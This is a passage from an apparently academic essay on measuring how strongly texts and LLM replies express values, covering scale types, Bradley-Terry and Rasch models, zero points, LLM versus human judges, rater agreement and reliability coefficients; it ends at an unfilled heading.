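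| Interval | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | The gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C. |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive constant | length | A is twice as far from neutral as B. |

### Order

A claim about order, that one text expresses the value more strongly than another, needs the least evidence. Raters must choose that text more often than chance would explain, the texts must not form a persistent cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), and new raters must reach the same result. A long ranking can be sound as a whole even though neighbouring texts often fail the first condition, because with twenty comparisons per text the standard errors are larger than the gaps between neighbours' scores.

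An average depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. Suppose one model's three replies score 0, 0 and 3, and another model's all score 0.9. The first model has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.9. Taking the square root of every score keeps all six replies in the same order, but the second model now has the higher average, 0.95 against 0.58. The second model has the higher median both times. Stevens warned that averages of ordinal scores are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, but he also admitted that averaging them often gives fruitful results and saw no point in banning it. Still, reporting how far a prompt moved a model's average score assumes that distances on the scale are meaningful.

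### Distance

A comparative scale measures the distance between two texts by how often raters confuse them. If a rater picks reply A over reply B 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between the replies is ln 3, or 1.10. If another rater picks A 90 per cent of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is ln 9, or 2.20. The gap doubles because the second rater is more consistent, even though the replies are the same and neither rater has made a mistake.

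In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone took as his natural unit the spread of the impressions that a single specimen makes on one person. Another person or LLM judge can have a different spread and therefore a different unit. A report that new training raised benevolence "by 2 points" means little unless it names the judge.

The ratios between gaps can stay the same when the rater changes. If one rater picks text A over B and B over C 75 per cent of the time each, and a second rater makes each of these choices 90 per cent of the time, both find the two gaps equal. Their scales then differ only in unit and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Researchers can test for this by plotting one rater's gaps against the other's. A straight line through the origin means that the raters agree about relative spacing and differ only in consistency, while a curve means that they disagree about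 the spacing. If the line is straight, researchers can put the raters' scores on a common scale by expressing every gap as a multiple of the gap between two fixed anchor texts.

### Human and LLM scales for the same comments

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared a scale built from LLM ratings with one built from human ratings. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness, including whether a comment is disrespectful, insults or dehumanizes a group, or calls for violence or genocide. Nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments.

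To build the scales, they used a Rasch model, which has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry model but sets each text against the questions instead of against other texts. For two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree",

log odds of the more hateful answer = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*

Here *θ* is the hatefulness of the comment, *δ* is how much hatefulness the question requires, *α* is the severity of the rater, and *τ* is the additional hatefulness required for that particular answer. A severe rater here is one who is less likely to call a given comment hateful. The model separates the hatefulness of a comment from the rater's general tendency to find comments hateful, which a plain average can't do.

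The human and LLM scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but their spacing matched less well. With the two scales aligned at the question about sentiment, the questions about respect, attack and insult had similar spacing on both, while those about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLM scale. Greater consistency in the LLMs' answers can't fully explain this difference, because it would have stretched all the gaps by the same factor. Two questions also changed rank. The LLMs called a comment "hate speech" more readily than the human scale would predict, and "dehumanizing" less readily.

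Individual comments suggest why. About 88 per cent of both people and LLMs rated one comment about disabled people as violent, but 75 per cent of people and only 11 per cent of LLMs rated it as genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol think that LLMs read the severe questions more literally than people do. They also suspect that safety training leads LLMs to apply the general label to almost any negative language near the name of a group.

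The study also tested whether the answer options worked as a scale. Each step from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" should require more hatefulness than the step before. In the LLM ratings, the steps were out of order for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean more hatefulness. The LLMs still agreed well with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha for violence was 0.758, where 1 means perfect agreement. Human raters had trouble with the same three questions, and the human scale merges the five answers to each of them into two.

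This evidence comes from direct ratings of hatefulness, and the results may differ for values. But a study of benevolence could copy the design by having people and LLMs compare the same pairs, fitting a scale to each set of choices, and checking separately whether the scales agree on order and on spacing. Even with a rank correlation of 0.9, the scales could differ in spacing at the top, where strongly steered replies end up.

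### Whether equal gaps are equal differences

Agreement between two raters about spacing doesn't by itself show that two pairs of texts with equal gaps differ by equal amounts of benevolence. The usual argument that they do starts from Thurstone's law. If the impressions that texts make vary equally all along the scale, pairs of texts that raters confuse equally often must be equally far apart. Thurstone knew this conclusion as the Fullerton-Cattell theorem and thought it was no doubt correct for many simple series of stimuli.

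The premise that impressions of every text vary equally is weak. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes two specimens with the same position on the scale, one easy to judge and the other difficult. Suppose two replies both lie one unit above a third in benevolence, but one is clear and the other might be sarcastic. If impressions of the clear reply and the third reply each have a spread of 0.5, and impressions of the ambiguous reply have a spread of 2, raters will prefer the clear reply to the third 92 per cent of the time and the ambiguous reply to the third only 69 per cent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would estimate gaps of 2.5 and 0.8 for these equal distances. Ambiguity shrinks the estimated gap between a text and those it is compared with, so an ironic or hedged reply can look weaker than it is. Claims about distance therefore need the test for equal spreads that Thurstone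 called for.

Critics have attacked this way of getting a unit since Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, built a theory of sensation on just-noticeable differences in the nineteenth century. Dzhafarov and Colonius think much of the criticism rests on a misreading of Fechner, though they concede that the way he explained his theory contributed to it.

The psychologist Joel Michell raises a more fundamental objection in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (2012). He argues that some attributes have an order but no distances, because the steps between their degrees differ in kind. One prison can be more secure than another, yet a higher wall and a better-trained guard may not be amounts of the same thing. In his clearest example, which comes from Kant, "human" is a narrower concept than "primate", and "primate" is narrower than "mammal", but the difference between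 humans and other primates is neither larger nor smaller than the difference between primates and other mammals.

Benevolence could be like this. One reply offers the dying neighbour sympathy, a second adds money, and a third adds a promise to sit with her at night. The order is clear because each reply includes the one before. But on Michell's view, the step from sympathy to money and the step from money to time may have no common measure, so the question of which is larger would have no answer.

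The spacing between Bradley-Terry scores is more than a convention, because stretching the scores arbitrarily would spoil the model's predictions. Michell argues that this doesn't show the attribute has real distances, since an attribute without them can still produce answers that fit such models. The models infer distances from the raters' errors, and he sees no independent reason to think that errors measure amounts. A perfectly consistent rater's choices would give the order of the texts but no finite gaps between them.

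Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, answers Michell on other grounds. One of Michell's main examples is a scale of old people's independence, which lists twelve abilities from climbing stairs to bowel control. Michell treats independence as just this collection of abilities. Larroulet Philippi points out that if so, two people who lose their abilities in different orders can't be ranked, and independence isn't even ordinal. A scientist can instead posit a single property behind the abilities, as physicists did with temperature long before they could measure it well.

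The first of these points carries over well to texts. If one reply offers money without sympathy and another offers sympathy without money, neither includes the other, yet raters can often agree on which is more benevolent, so they must be judging by something other than inclusion. The second point requires further work. Larroulet Philippi says that positing a quantity makes sense only as part of a long search for quantitative laws, and that most human attributes still lack theories that are detailed enough. VALUEFLOW doesn't look for such a law, which for value intensity might relate score gaps to something that researchers measure independently, such as how much money readers expect the writer of a reply to give.

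Until someone does, it is safest to read a gap of 1.10 as meaning only that these raters pick the higher text three times out of four. That is enough to compare prompts or models under one judge, but it doesn't show that equal gaps reflect equal differences in benevolence.

### Zero

Comparisons alone don't establish a zero point, so they don't show whether a text supports or opposes a value. Stevens thought psychologists seldom needed a true zero, because people have large amounts of attributes such as intelligence compared with the differences between them. Measuring value intensity does require a zero, because texts fall on both sides of neutral. Researchers have three ways to find the neutral point.

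Researchers can set the scale's zero by adding neutral texts as anchors. Raters compare these with the other texts, and the average score of the neutral ones becomes zero. But texts can be neutral in different ways. Advice on insuring a watch has nothing to do with benevolence, while a reply that gives equally good reasons for and against helping a hospice is largely about it. Researchers should include both kinds. If the balanced texts score 0.8 higher than the irrelevant ones, the zero is uncertain by about that much, no matter how many comparisons the study includes.

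Asking a separate question about each text is more direct. Kim and colleagues asked seven LLMs whether each text supports a value, opposes it or has nothing to do with it, coded the answers as 1, −1 and 0, and took the median. When the answers were scattered, they repeated the question for a broader value, and they dropped texts that remained ambiguous. They used the answers to label texts, but a researcher could also use such answers to place the scale's zero at the score where "supports" and "opposes" are equally common. Dropping the ambiguous texts would then be a mistake, because many of them probably lie close to that zero.

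The third remedy is a threshold question, such as "Does this reply express at least some support for benevolence?" The analyst fits the answers together with the comparisons and treats the threshold as one more text, with a score *t*:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s* − *t*)))

The three replies have scores of 1.10, 0 and −1.10. If 75 per cent of raters say that the lowest one expresses some support, it lies 1.10 above the threshold *t*, so *t* is −2.20. Relative to the threshold, the replies score 3.30, 2.20 and 1.10, so all three count as support. The model also predicts that 90 per cent of raters will say the same of the middle reply and 96 per cent of the top one, and the researcher can check these predictions.

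| Remedy | Extra work for raters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral anchor texts | more comparisons | different kinds of neutral text may get different scores |
| Support, oppose or unrelated | one question per text | few answers of "supports" or "opposes" near the boundary |
| Threshold question | one question per text | strict and lenient raters put the threshold in different places |

A judge's strictness can matter a great deal. On 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people, Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine LLMs called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. Severity ran from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. The difference, 1.09, is almost exactly the gap between two of the hospice replies, so a change of judge could turn a mildly supportive reply into a neutral one. The threshold question is probably still the best of the three, because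 it places the boundary in the same units as the scores and gives it a standard error. But people should answer it for at least a sample of texts, and neutral anchors can check the result. A second question, about "at least some opposition", would show how wide the neutral region is.

Even a well-placed zero only weakly supports statements about ratios. With the threshold at −2.20, the top reply is three times as far from neutral as the bottom one. If only 60 per cent of raters had said yes to the bottom reply, the threshold would be −1.51 and the ratio 6.4.

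### One line or two

A scale from opposition through neutral to support assumes that a text with nothing to say about a value belongs halfway between one that attacks it and one that praises it. Kim and colleagues make this assumption and describe the single dimension as a deliberate trade-off for the sake of interpretability and stability. Four replies show what it leaves out:

| Reply | Relevance to tradition | Stance |
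|---|---|---|
| "This village has always looked after its own. Keep that up." | high | supports |
| "The custom holds the village together, but it also keeps people poor." | high | mixed |
| "Check that the watch comes with a guarantee." | none | none |
| "Forget what the village has always done." | high | opposes |

On a single scale, the second and third replies both fall in the middle. The alternative is to measure relevance and stance separately, as Borenstein and colleagues did with their two programs.

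The comparisons can show whether the single line is good enough. If supportive texts beat unrelated ones 90 per cent of the time, and unrelated texts beat opposing ones 90 per cent of the time, supportive texts should beat opposing ones 98.8 per cent of the time. If they did so only 90 per cent of the time, that would mean the unrelated texts don't lie on the line between the other two groups. A rate of 97 per cent would be weak evidence of this, because a few careless clicks by raters lower all the highest rates.

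A stronger test uses a second set of comparisons, in which raters choose the text that has more to do with tradition, whether for or against. If a single scale from opposition to support is enough, plotting these relevance scores against the support scores gives a V, with relevance lowest at neutral and rising on both sides. Mixed replies would break this pattern because they would be highly relevant but near neutral on support. Researchers could also hold back some of the comparisons and check whether two scores per text predict them better than one.

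Models that behave differently can have the same average score. Suppose one model supports tradition at +5 in ten replies out of a hundred and ignores it in the rest, while another supports it at +0.5 in every reply. Both average +0.5 if replies that ignore tradition count as 0. Someone worried about occasional strong support would want to tell these models apart, and can do so by reporting how many replies bear on tradition and the average stance of those replies.

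### Scores for different values

Kim and colleagues say that a VALUEFLOW score has meaning only relative to other scores for the same value, so a +5 for tradition and a +5 for benevolence do not indicate equal strength. Even without rescaling, scores for different values would not be comparable, because the size of the unit depends on how consistent the raters are. If raters find benevolence easier to recognise than tradition, they will be more consistent in judging which of two texts expresses more of it, and the benevolence scores will be further apart.

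One way to link the two scales is to ask raters whether one text supports tradition more strongly than another supports benevolence. They could probably answer in extreme cases, such as when a reply that calls the village's customs sacred is compared with one that mildly recommends a donation. But they would need a standard that applies to both values, and the most obvious one is the force of the language. The combined scale might then measure forcefulness. A statement about a reply's position on each scale is easier to defend, for example that it supports tradition more strongly than 80 per cent of the replies to the same question and benevolence more strongly than 60 per cent of them.

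Many studies compare values with each other and not texts. This produces what psychologists call ipsative scores, which describe the relative standing of values within one person, model or text. Imagine that a common scale did exist and gave these results:

| Model | Benevolence | Tradition | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 5 | benevolence |
| Y | 2 | 3 | tradition |

Model Y puts tradition first and model X puts it second, yet X supports tradition more strongly.

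Tim's value rankings are ipsative, meaning that they compare a model's values with each other and not with another model's. A value can win a comparison even when the text expresses it weakly, as "legal justice" did in the example about recovering deleted files, with a grade of only 2 out of 6. A higher score also doesn't mean that one model expresses a value more strongly than another. GPT-4.1-mini ranks "dramatic craft" sixth, with a score of 1.71, and Grok-4 ranks it twelfth, with 3.69. The gap between "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" is 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 for Grok-4, which implies that the higher-scoring value wins 85 and 99.9 per cent of the time, respectively. Grok-4 chose more consistently between the two values, but this doesn't show that it writes more dramatically. When an automated auditor held longer conversations with four models, the rankings did better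 than chance at predicting which of two values a model would express more. Predictions about which of two models would lean further towards a value worked only for some pairs of models.

*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler count. Nine LLMs responded to 3,302 dilemmas, each of which escalates over five steps and sets one moral value against another at every step. A value's score is the share of its contests in which a model chose it, minus 0.5, so scores run from −0.5 to 0.5. Most models ranked care first, then fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty and loyalty. Care's score stayed between 0.13 and 0.24 throughout. Fairness rose from 0.026 to 0.182 for Gemini, and loyalty fell from −0.232 to −0.314 for one of the GLM models.

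Negative scores don't establish that a model is averse to a value, though Wu and colleagues describe them as aversion. Each choice for one value is a choice against another, so the scores must sum to zero when weighted by the number of contests. Some values will therefore score below zero even if the model supports all six. Loyalty, at −0.232, still won about 27 per cent of its contests, and its later fall could mean that it faced more compelling values in the final steps. To find out whether a model expresses less loyalty, researchers would have to compare its replies on loyalty alone.

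### Tests for irrelevant influences

A scale can have a sound order, unit and zero and still measure the wrong thing. Long replies, vivid descriptions, words like "kind" and grave situations can all raise a benevolence score without any stronger endorsement of benevolence. The most direct test is to rewrite a reply so that only one such feature changes:

| Feature | Original | Rewrite | Expected change in score |
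|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "Give the hospice the whole sum." | adds three sentences on arranging a bank transfer | none |
| Vivid wording | "Give the hospice the whole sum." | adds a detailed description of the ward | none |
| Value words | "Buy the watch." | "You're a kind, caring person. Buy the watch." | none |
| Gravity | "Give the hospice the whole sum." | the hospice will close tomorrow without the money | none |
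| Endorsement | "Give the hospice the whole sum." | "Give the hospice a small part of the sum." | lower |

Researchers also need rewrites that should change the score, like those in the last row, because a judge that ignored every difference between texts would pass the first four tests. They can then compare the sizes of the two kinds of change. If extra length moves the score by 0.1 and weaker endorsement moves it by 1.5, length has little effect. If both move it by 0.5, the scale largely measures length.

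Raters should compare the original and the rewrite separately with the same set of other replies, since seeing the two side by side would reveal what the researcher had changed. It takes about 800 independent comparisons to detect a shift in the win rate from 50 to 55 per cent, so the test should pool many rewritten replies. People also need to check the rewrites, because an LLM told to lengthen a reply will often add reasons for the donation, which may strengthen the endorsement. A passionate recommendation does express more support, so a rewrite that tests vivid wording should make the description of the ward more vivid and leave the recommendation unchanged.

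Sachdeva and Boudol used the severity term of the Rasch model to test two irrelevant influences. When they reversed the order of the ten questions, four of the nine LLMs became significantly less likely to call comments hateful. The odds of choosing the more hateful of two answers fell by a factor of between 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. They also let each LLM's severity vary with the group that a comment targeted, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were significant. All nine LLMs were more likely than expected to find hatefulness in comments about Muslims, and most were less likely than expected to find it in comments about gay people. The order effect is clearly an error, because the comments were identical. The differences between groups are harder to interpret, because "expected" means in line with the human scores, and the bias could be in those scores rather than in the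 LLMs.

Graded instructions like those in VALUEFLOW can also test the scale, because scores should rise at each step from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values". Most models roughly showed this pattern, which supports the scale. When Phi-4's scores barely move, it is unclear whether the model ignored the instruction or the scale missed a real change. Rising scores can also mislead, because a model told that it "strongly values" something may simply repeat value words. Texts that people have written at agreed levels of strength would avoid both problems. Both tests can show that the steps come in the right order, but not that they are equal in size.

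Researchers can also look at how scores for related values move together. Kim and colleagues steered benevolence indirectly, by asking for its two components, caring and dependability, and steered "face", the concern for one's public image, through power and security. The results broadly matched direct steering in direction and size. This is better evidence than a rise after a direct instruction, because the prompt never names the value that the judge scores. But a judge could still give any warm reply a high score on every agreeable value. Researchers could test for this by changing only the recipient in a reply that gives money to the village hospice. If the money goes to famine relief abroad instead, the score for benevolence should fall and the score for universalism should rise, whereas a judge that responds only to warmth would leave both unchanged.

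## How far human raters agree

Most checks on a scale of value intensity compare it with human judgments, and people often disagree about the values in a text. How much this matters depends on the kind of agreement required. A rater can agree with her own earlier judgments, two raters can agree with each other, and a scale built from many people's choices can match one built from another group's. Two groups can produce nearly the same scale even when two individuals hardly agree.

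### One rater, two raters, two groups

In one of the earlier replies about the hospice, the speaker loves the patients dearly and will send each of them a card. In another, she spends all her savings on a night nurse for one dying neighbour. Suppose raters choose the nurse reply as more benevolent in 60 per cent of comparisons. This could mean that every rater is unsure and chooses it 60 per cent of the time, or that 60 per cent of raters always choose it and the other 40 per cent always choose the card reply.

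| How often they agree | Every rater is unsure | Raters are split |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, asked twice | 52% | 100% |
| Two raters | 52% | 52% |
| The majorities of two groups of 101 raters | 96% | 96% |

In both cases the Bradley-Terry gap is 0.41, and two raters agree only slightly more often than chance, yet the majority verdict almost always repeats. Only asking the same raters again can distinguish the two cases. If raters agree with themselves much more often than with each other, they are reading the texts differently. The second rating has to come late enough for raters to have forgotten their first answer, because remembering it would also make them agree with themselves.

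The same thing happens with ratings. If two people's ratings have a correlation of *r*, and their errors are independent, the averages of two groups of *k* people should have a correlation of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.2, this gives a correlation of 0.71 between groups of ten, 0.83 between groups of twenty and 0.93 between groups of fifty. Averaging cancels out the quirks of single raters. A high correlation between groups shows that a new crowd would produce the same average, but it doesn't show that any one person reads the texts that way.

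### Nineteen values in real posts

Epstein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.2 between two people's ratings of the same social media post. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans who had installed a browser extension, then selected 5,227 posts, including extra ones for the rarer values. Next, 1,079 people each rated 30 posts for Schwartz's 19 narrower values, on a scale from 0 to 6. In total, 5,211 posts received ratings, typically from six people each. Every rater had first completed a short training on what the values mean and passed a test on four more posts.

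The mean rank correlation was 0.20 between two raters and 0.26 between one rater and the average of the others. Agreement rose slowly as more people were included in the average. One person's ratings had a correlation of roughly 0.29 with the average of about eight others, below the 0.37 expected if errors were independent. One likely reason for the gap is that the researchers rounded the averages to whole numbers, which discards information when most ratings are close to zero.

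These correlations are calculated across the 19 values within a single post. They measure whether two people agree, for example, that a post expresses caring more than achievement. Measuring value intensity requires agreement about whether one post expresses caring more than another post does. Someone who sees humility everywhere would rate it unusually high relative to the other values in each post, but could still rank the posts on humility in the same order as other raters.

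Epstein and colleagues also describe the measure as extremely conservative. If one rater finds only caring in a post and another finds only achievement, the correlation is slightly negative, although they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If both find no values, the correlation is undefined, so the post is excluded even though the raters agree perfectly. The rating procedure probably lowered agreement too. Raters judged broad groups of values first and saw the narrower values only for the groups they had marked as present, so a single disagreement about a group could leave one rater with zeros on several values.

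They therefore also measured how far each person's rating was from the average of the other raters. The typical distance was 1.1 points across all values. It was largest for humility and caring (1.6 each) and dependability (1.5), and smallest for personal security (0.4). Caring and dependability are the two parts of benevolence, so benevolence is among the hardest values to agree on. The small distance for personal security mostly shows that people agree when a value is absent, since even the posts selected for it had an average rating of only 0.6. Preservation of nature is better evidence of agreement, because the typical distance was only 0.7 even though posts selected for it averaged 3.1 and the others 0.5.

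Part of the disagreement comes from the raters' own values. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. These were achievement, stimulation, and two kinds each of self-direction, power and security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. But humility, caring and dependability are not among the eight, so projection probably isn't the main reason for the largest disagreements.

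The researchers then tried to predict how each person would rate a post. A version of GPT-4o trained on the average ratings of 600 high-agreement posts reached a correlation of 0.29 with individual ratings. Adding each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised this to 0.33. The researchers had picked those questions because a pilot group's disagreements about them helped explain the 51 members' other disagreements.

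The result is 66 per cent better than the agreement between two people, but most of the improvement came from predicting the average, which is less noisy than another person's ratings. Only 0.04 of the total gain of 0.13 came with the calibration answers. Even that 0.04 may not all come from fitting the individual rater, because the second stage also learned from ratings of many more posts.

### Easier tasks and clearer texts

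Other studies of Schwartz's values report much higher agreement. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), two of twelve annotators independently chose the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts from the list of ten. They could consult a guide with definitions and examples. The two annotators chose the same value for 62.4 per cent of the texts. Random choices would agree about 10 per cent of the time, so the annotators achieved 52.4 of the 90 percentage points available above chance. This ratio, 0.58, is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

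In Borenstein and colleagues' study, three annotators for each value ranked sets of three Reddit posts or comments by how related they were to that value. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.63, with better agreement on security and universalism than on self-direction. If nobody gave ties, two annotators must have agreed on the order of 75 to 84 per cent of pairs on average. By that rough standard, the 85 per cent agreement between people and VALUEFLOW's database is about as good as agreement between two people, although the texts and the question were different.

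| Study | Task | Choice of texts | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | rate one post on 19 values | real feeds, with extra posts for rare values | rank correlation of 0.20 across values |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | choose the main value out of ten | two LLMs agreed on the main value | kappa of 0.58 |
| Borenstein and colleagues | rank three posts by relevance to one value | high, medium and low scores from a trained classifier | rank correlation of 0.63 across posts |
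| Borenstein and colleagues | label a post's stance towards one value | high scores from the same classifier | kappa of 0.47 |

These figures use different measures, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. They do show what makes agreement easier.

Some of the difference comes from how each study chose its texts. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts for which two LLMs named the same main value, which was about a third of the texts both had labelled. They then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. This removed most of the unclear texts, which are common in a real feed. Borenstein and colleagues deliberately chose posts that were far apart, which makes ranking easier. But the gaps may have been smaller than they intended, because the classifier's order correlated at only 0.51 with the annotators' average ranking.

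The tasks also differ. Raters can choose a text's main value without judging how strongly the text expresses it, and two people can make the same choice while disagreeing about every other value in the text. Ranking posts on a single value doesn't require raters to decide which values matter most in each post or to give numerical scores. Only a study that gave the same people the same texts under each task could show how much of the difference in agreement comes from the task.

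Value intensity has a direction as well as a strength, and the stance labels suggest that studies of it should expect raters to disagree about direction. Two annotators labelled 200 posts as positive, negative or neutral/unrelated. Their kappa was only 0.47, even though they had just three options and the classifier was confident that every post bore on the value. Rankings and ratings of relevance both avoid the question of direction. For example, Epstein and colleagues' calibration questions asked how far a post "reflects" a value, so one rater could give an attack on tradition a 6 and another a 0.

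### Noise or different readings

Researchers who build datasets have usually treated disagreement as noise. They assume that each text has one correct score, that raters miss it through haste, fatigue or misunderstanding, and that averaging enough ratings recovers it. There is good evidence that some disagreement is noise. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's raters often changed their own ratings when they saw a phrase again. When Borenstein and colleagues' two annotators discussed their conflicting stance labels, they settled on an answer for every post. One of them may have overlooked something each time, though some agreements may only show that one gave way to end the argument.

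The opposing view, perspectivism, treats at least some disagreement as information about the readers. Epstein and colleagues, who take this view, describe a post about a football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater saw dependability and caring in it, reasoning that it is important to thank people who inspire us. Another saw a story about the player's success. Neither rater was careless, and averaging their ratings would match neither reading.

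*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, an argument that a multi-party system would bring "many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator linked it to universalism and another to achievement and personal security. The researchers trained programs to predict which arguments four annotators would disagree about. The best program scored 0.80 on F1, a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.51 for random guessing.

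This shows that disagreement depends on the text, which is consistent with both explanations. A vague argument could divide readers who hold different ideas of a value, or cause more slips among readers who share the same idea. The study also tried to infer disagreements by predicting each annotator's labels separately and comparing the predictions. This should have worked if annotators had strong and stable readings of their own, but it scored between 0.25 and 0.36, worse than guessing. The failure isn't conclusive, partly because these programs had less balanced training data.

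The main question is whether a disagreement reflects a consistent difference in how a rater judges texts. If it does, the same rater should give the same unusual answer again, and her answers about some texts should predict her answers about others. Epstein and colleagues tested the second prediction with calibration questions and found a small effect. Researchers can test the first by repeating some comparisons to measure each rater's self-agreement.

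Comparing texts removes disagreement caused by raters using a rating scale differently, but raters may still understand the value itself differently. For example, a rater who thinks of benevolence mainly as tenderness will still choose the card reply over the nurse reply.

The low correlations in Epstein and colleagues' study can't be due mainly to some raters being stricter overall, because rank correlations already ignore that. Comparing posts on one value would also remove the effect of a rater's tendency to see that value everywhere, which the study's measure counts as disagreement. But it would not reconcile the two readings of the football post, because two people comparing it with a post about a promotion at work could still disagree about which expresses more caring, or more achievement.

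A pooled scale can be the right measure even when people read the texts differently. A company that wants to know how the public will react to its model's replies needs the average reaction and a measure of how widely people differ. The average is misleading when someone takes it for the reading that most people share. In the split case, the card and nurse replies are only 0.41 apart on the pooled scale, but raters who value tenderness and raters who value sacrifice would each place them far apart, in opposite orders.

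### Models that weight the raters

Some statistical models estimate how good each rater is and give the better ones more influence. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, designed one called Crowd-BT for paid online workers, some of whom click at random. It gives rater *k* a quality *η*<sub>k</sub>, the probability that the rater agrees with the true order of two texts:

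P(rater *k* picks A over B) = *η*<sub>k</sub> × P(A beats B) + (1 − *η*<sub>k</sub>) × P(B beats A)

The two probabilities on the right come from the Bradley-Terry model. A rater with a quality of 1 follows that model. A rater with a quality of 0.5 clicks at random, so her choices don't affect the scores. A rater with a quality near 0 usually picks the wrong text, so her choices in effect count in reverse. Chen and colleagues call such raters "malicious or poorly informed".

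Nobody knows the true order in advance, so the program estimates it together with each rater's quality, *η*. The choices alone don't show which raters are right, because the model fits equally well if every score changes sign and every *η* becomes 1 − *η*. Chen and colleagues therefore start by assuming that every rater is good. In practice, the program then treats the order most raters agree on as the true one.

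Crowd-BT's estimates of rater quality work well against random clicking, but they can hide a minority reading. Suppose a study contained only pairs in which tenderness and sacrifice conflict, and 40 per cent of raters always chose tenderness. Crowd-BT would give those raters a quality of 0 and reverse their choices, so the scores would look as if everyone had preferred sacrifice.

A milder version is more likely in practice. Suppose the minority agree with the majority on 80 per cent of all pairs, so their quality is 0.8 and the majority's is 1. On a disputed pair, 60 raters choose the nurse reply and 40 choose the card. From that pair alone, the model's best estimate is that the nurse reply wins 80 per cent of the time. This more than triples the gap, from 0.41 to 1.39.

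BT-σ, the model for LLM judges in *Who can we trust?*, divides the gap between two texts by each judge's own number:

P(judge *k* picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)/*σ*<sub>k</sub>))

With a gap of 2.20, a judge whose *σ* is 1 picks the higher text 90 per cent of the time, and a judge whose *σ* is 2 picks it 75 per cent of the time. The program estimates these numbers from the judges' probabilities, without human labels. On standard tests of text quality, BT-σ ranked texts better than averaging the judges, and judges with a low *σ* tended to produce fewer circular triads.

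BT-σ can't reverse a judge's choices as Crowd-BT can, because *σ* is always positive, but it can still give a minority reading less weight. An LLM judge could order every text without cycles and still get a high *σ* because its order differs from the other judges'. The same applies to the models for human raters in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), which estimate each annotator's precision and give the imprecise ones less influence. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also builds rater quality into the Bradley-Terry model, on the grounds that the quality of online participants varies widely.

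A researcher can use these models to find unusual raters, then decide what to do about them. Careless raters will also fail on obvious pairs and contradict their own earlier choices. The researcher can then check whether the raters rated low-quality agree with one another. Raters who click at random agree half the time. If the low-quality raters agree on 80 per cent of the disputed pairs, they share an interpretation and should have their own scale.

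### Scale separation reliability

Pairwise comparison is an increasingly common way to grade essays and other student work, where researchers call it comparative judgment. They usually report a coefficient called scale separation reliability. If *V* is the variance of the estimated scores and *E* is the average of their squared standard errors,

scale separation reliability = (*V* − *E*) / *V*

Subtracting *E* removes the variance due to estimation error, so the coefficient estimates what share of the spread in the scores is real. If *V* is 2 and *E* is 0.4, the coefficient is 0.8.

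The formula comes from the Rasch model. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) tested whether it keeps its meaning for comparisons, using data from 15 assessments, most of them in education. On average, an assessment had 51 pieces of work, 28 raters, and 27 comparisons per piece. The average coefficient was 0.80. For each assessment, they split the raters into two groups in up to 1,000 ways, fitted a scale to each group's choices and correlated the two scales. The coefficient estimated these correlations well, but the results were mixed when they treated it as a correlation with the true scores.

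They conclude that the coefficient can serve as a correlation between raters, but it correlates the scales of two groups and doesn't measure how far two individuals agree. In the example of the card and the nurse, the coefficient would be the same whether each rater was unsure or the raters disagreed with each other. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) adds that the coefficient may be too high when raters have different ideas of what they are judging, as they usually do with values.

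The coefficient also depends on how varied the texts are. With the same average squared error of 0.4, if the texts' scores have a variance of 0.8, the coefficient is only 0.5. A few replies that strongly attack benevolence would raise the coefficient for a whole study without making its ordinary replies any easier to tell apart.

Adaptive pairing, which matches texts with similar current scores, can severely inflate the coefficient. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that completely random choices can produce values above 0.8. As an extreme example, suppose twenty replies are equally benevolent, and ten win their first comparison by luck. If every later comparison is between two first-round winners or two first-round losers, the winners have won every comparison between the groups. The Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap between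 the groups then has no upper limit, and later rounds cannot correct it. Real adaptive designs are less extreme, but they also exaggerate the spread of the scores because they leave too few chances for early luck to even out.

The cleanest way to check an adaptive study is to have a second group of raters compare randomly chosen pairs, then fit a separate scale to their judgments and correlate it with the original.

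### How many comparisons and how many raters

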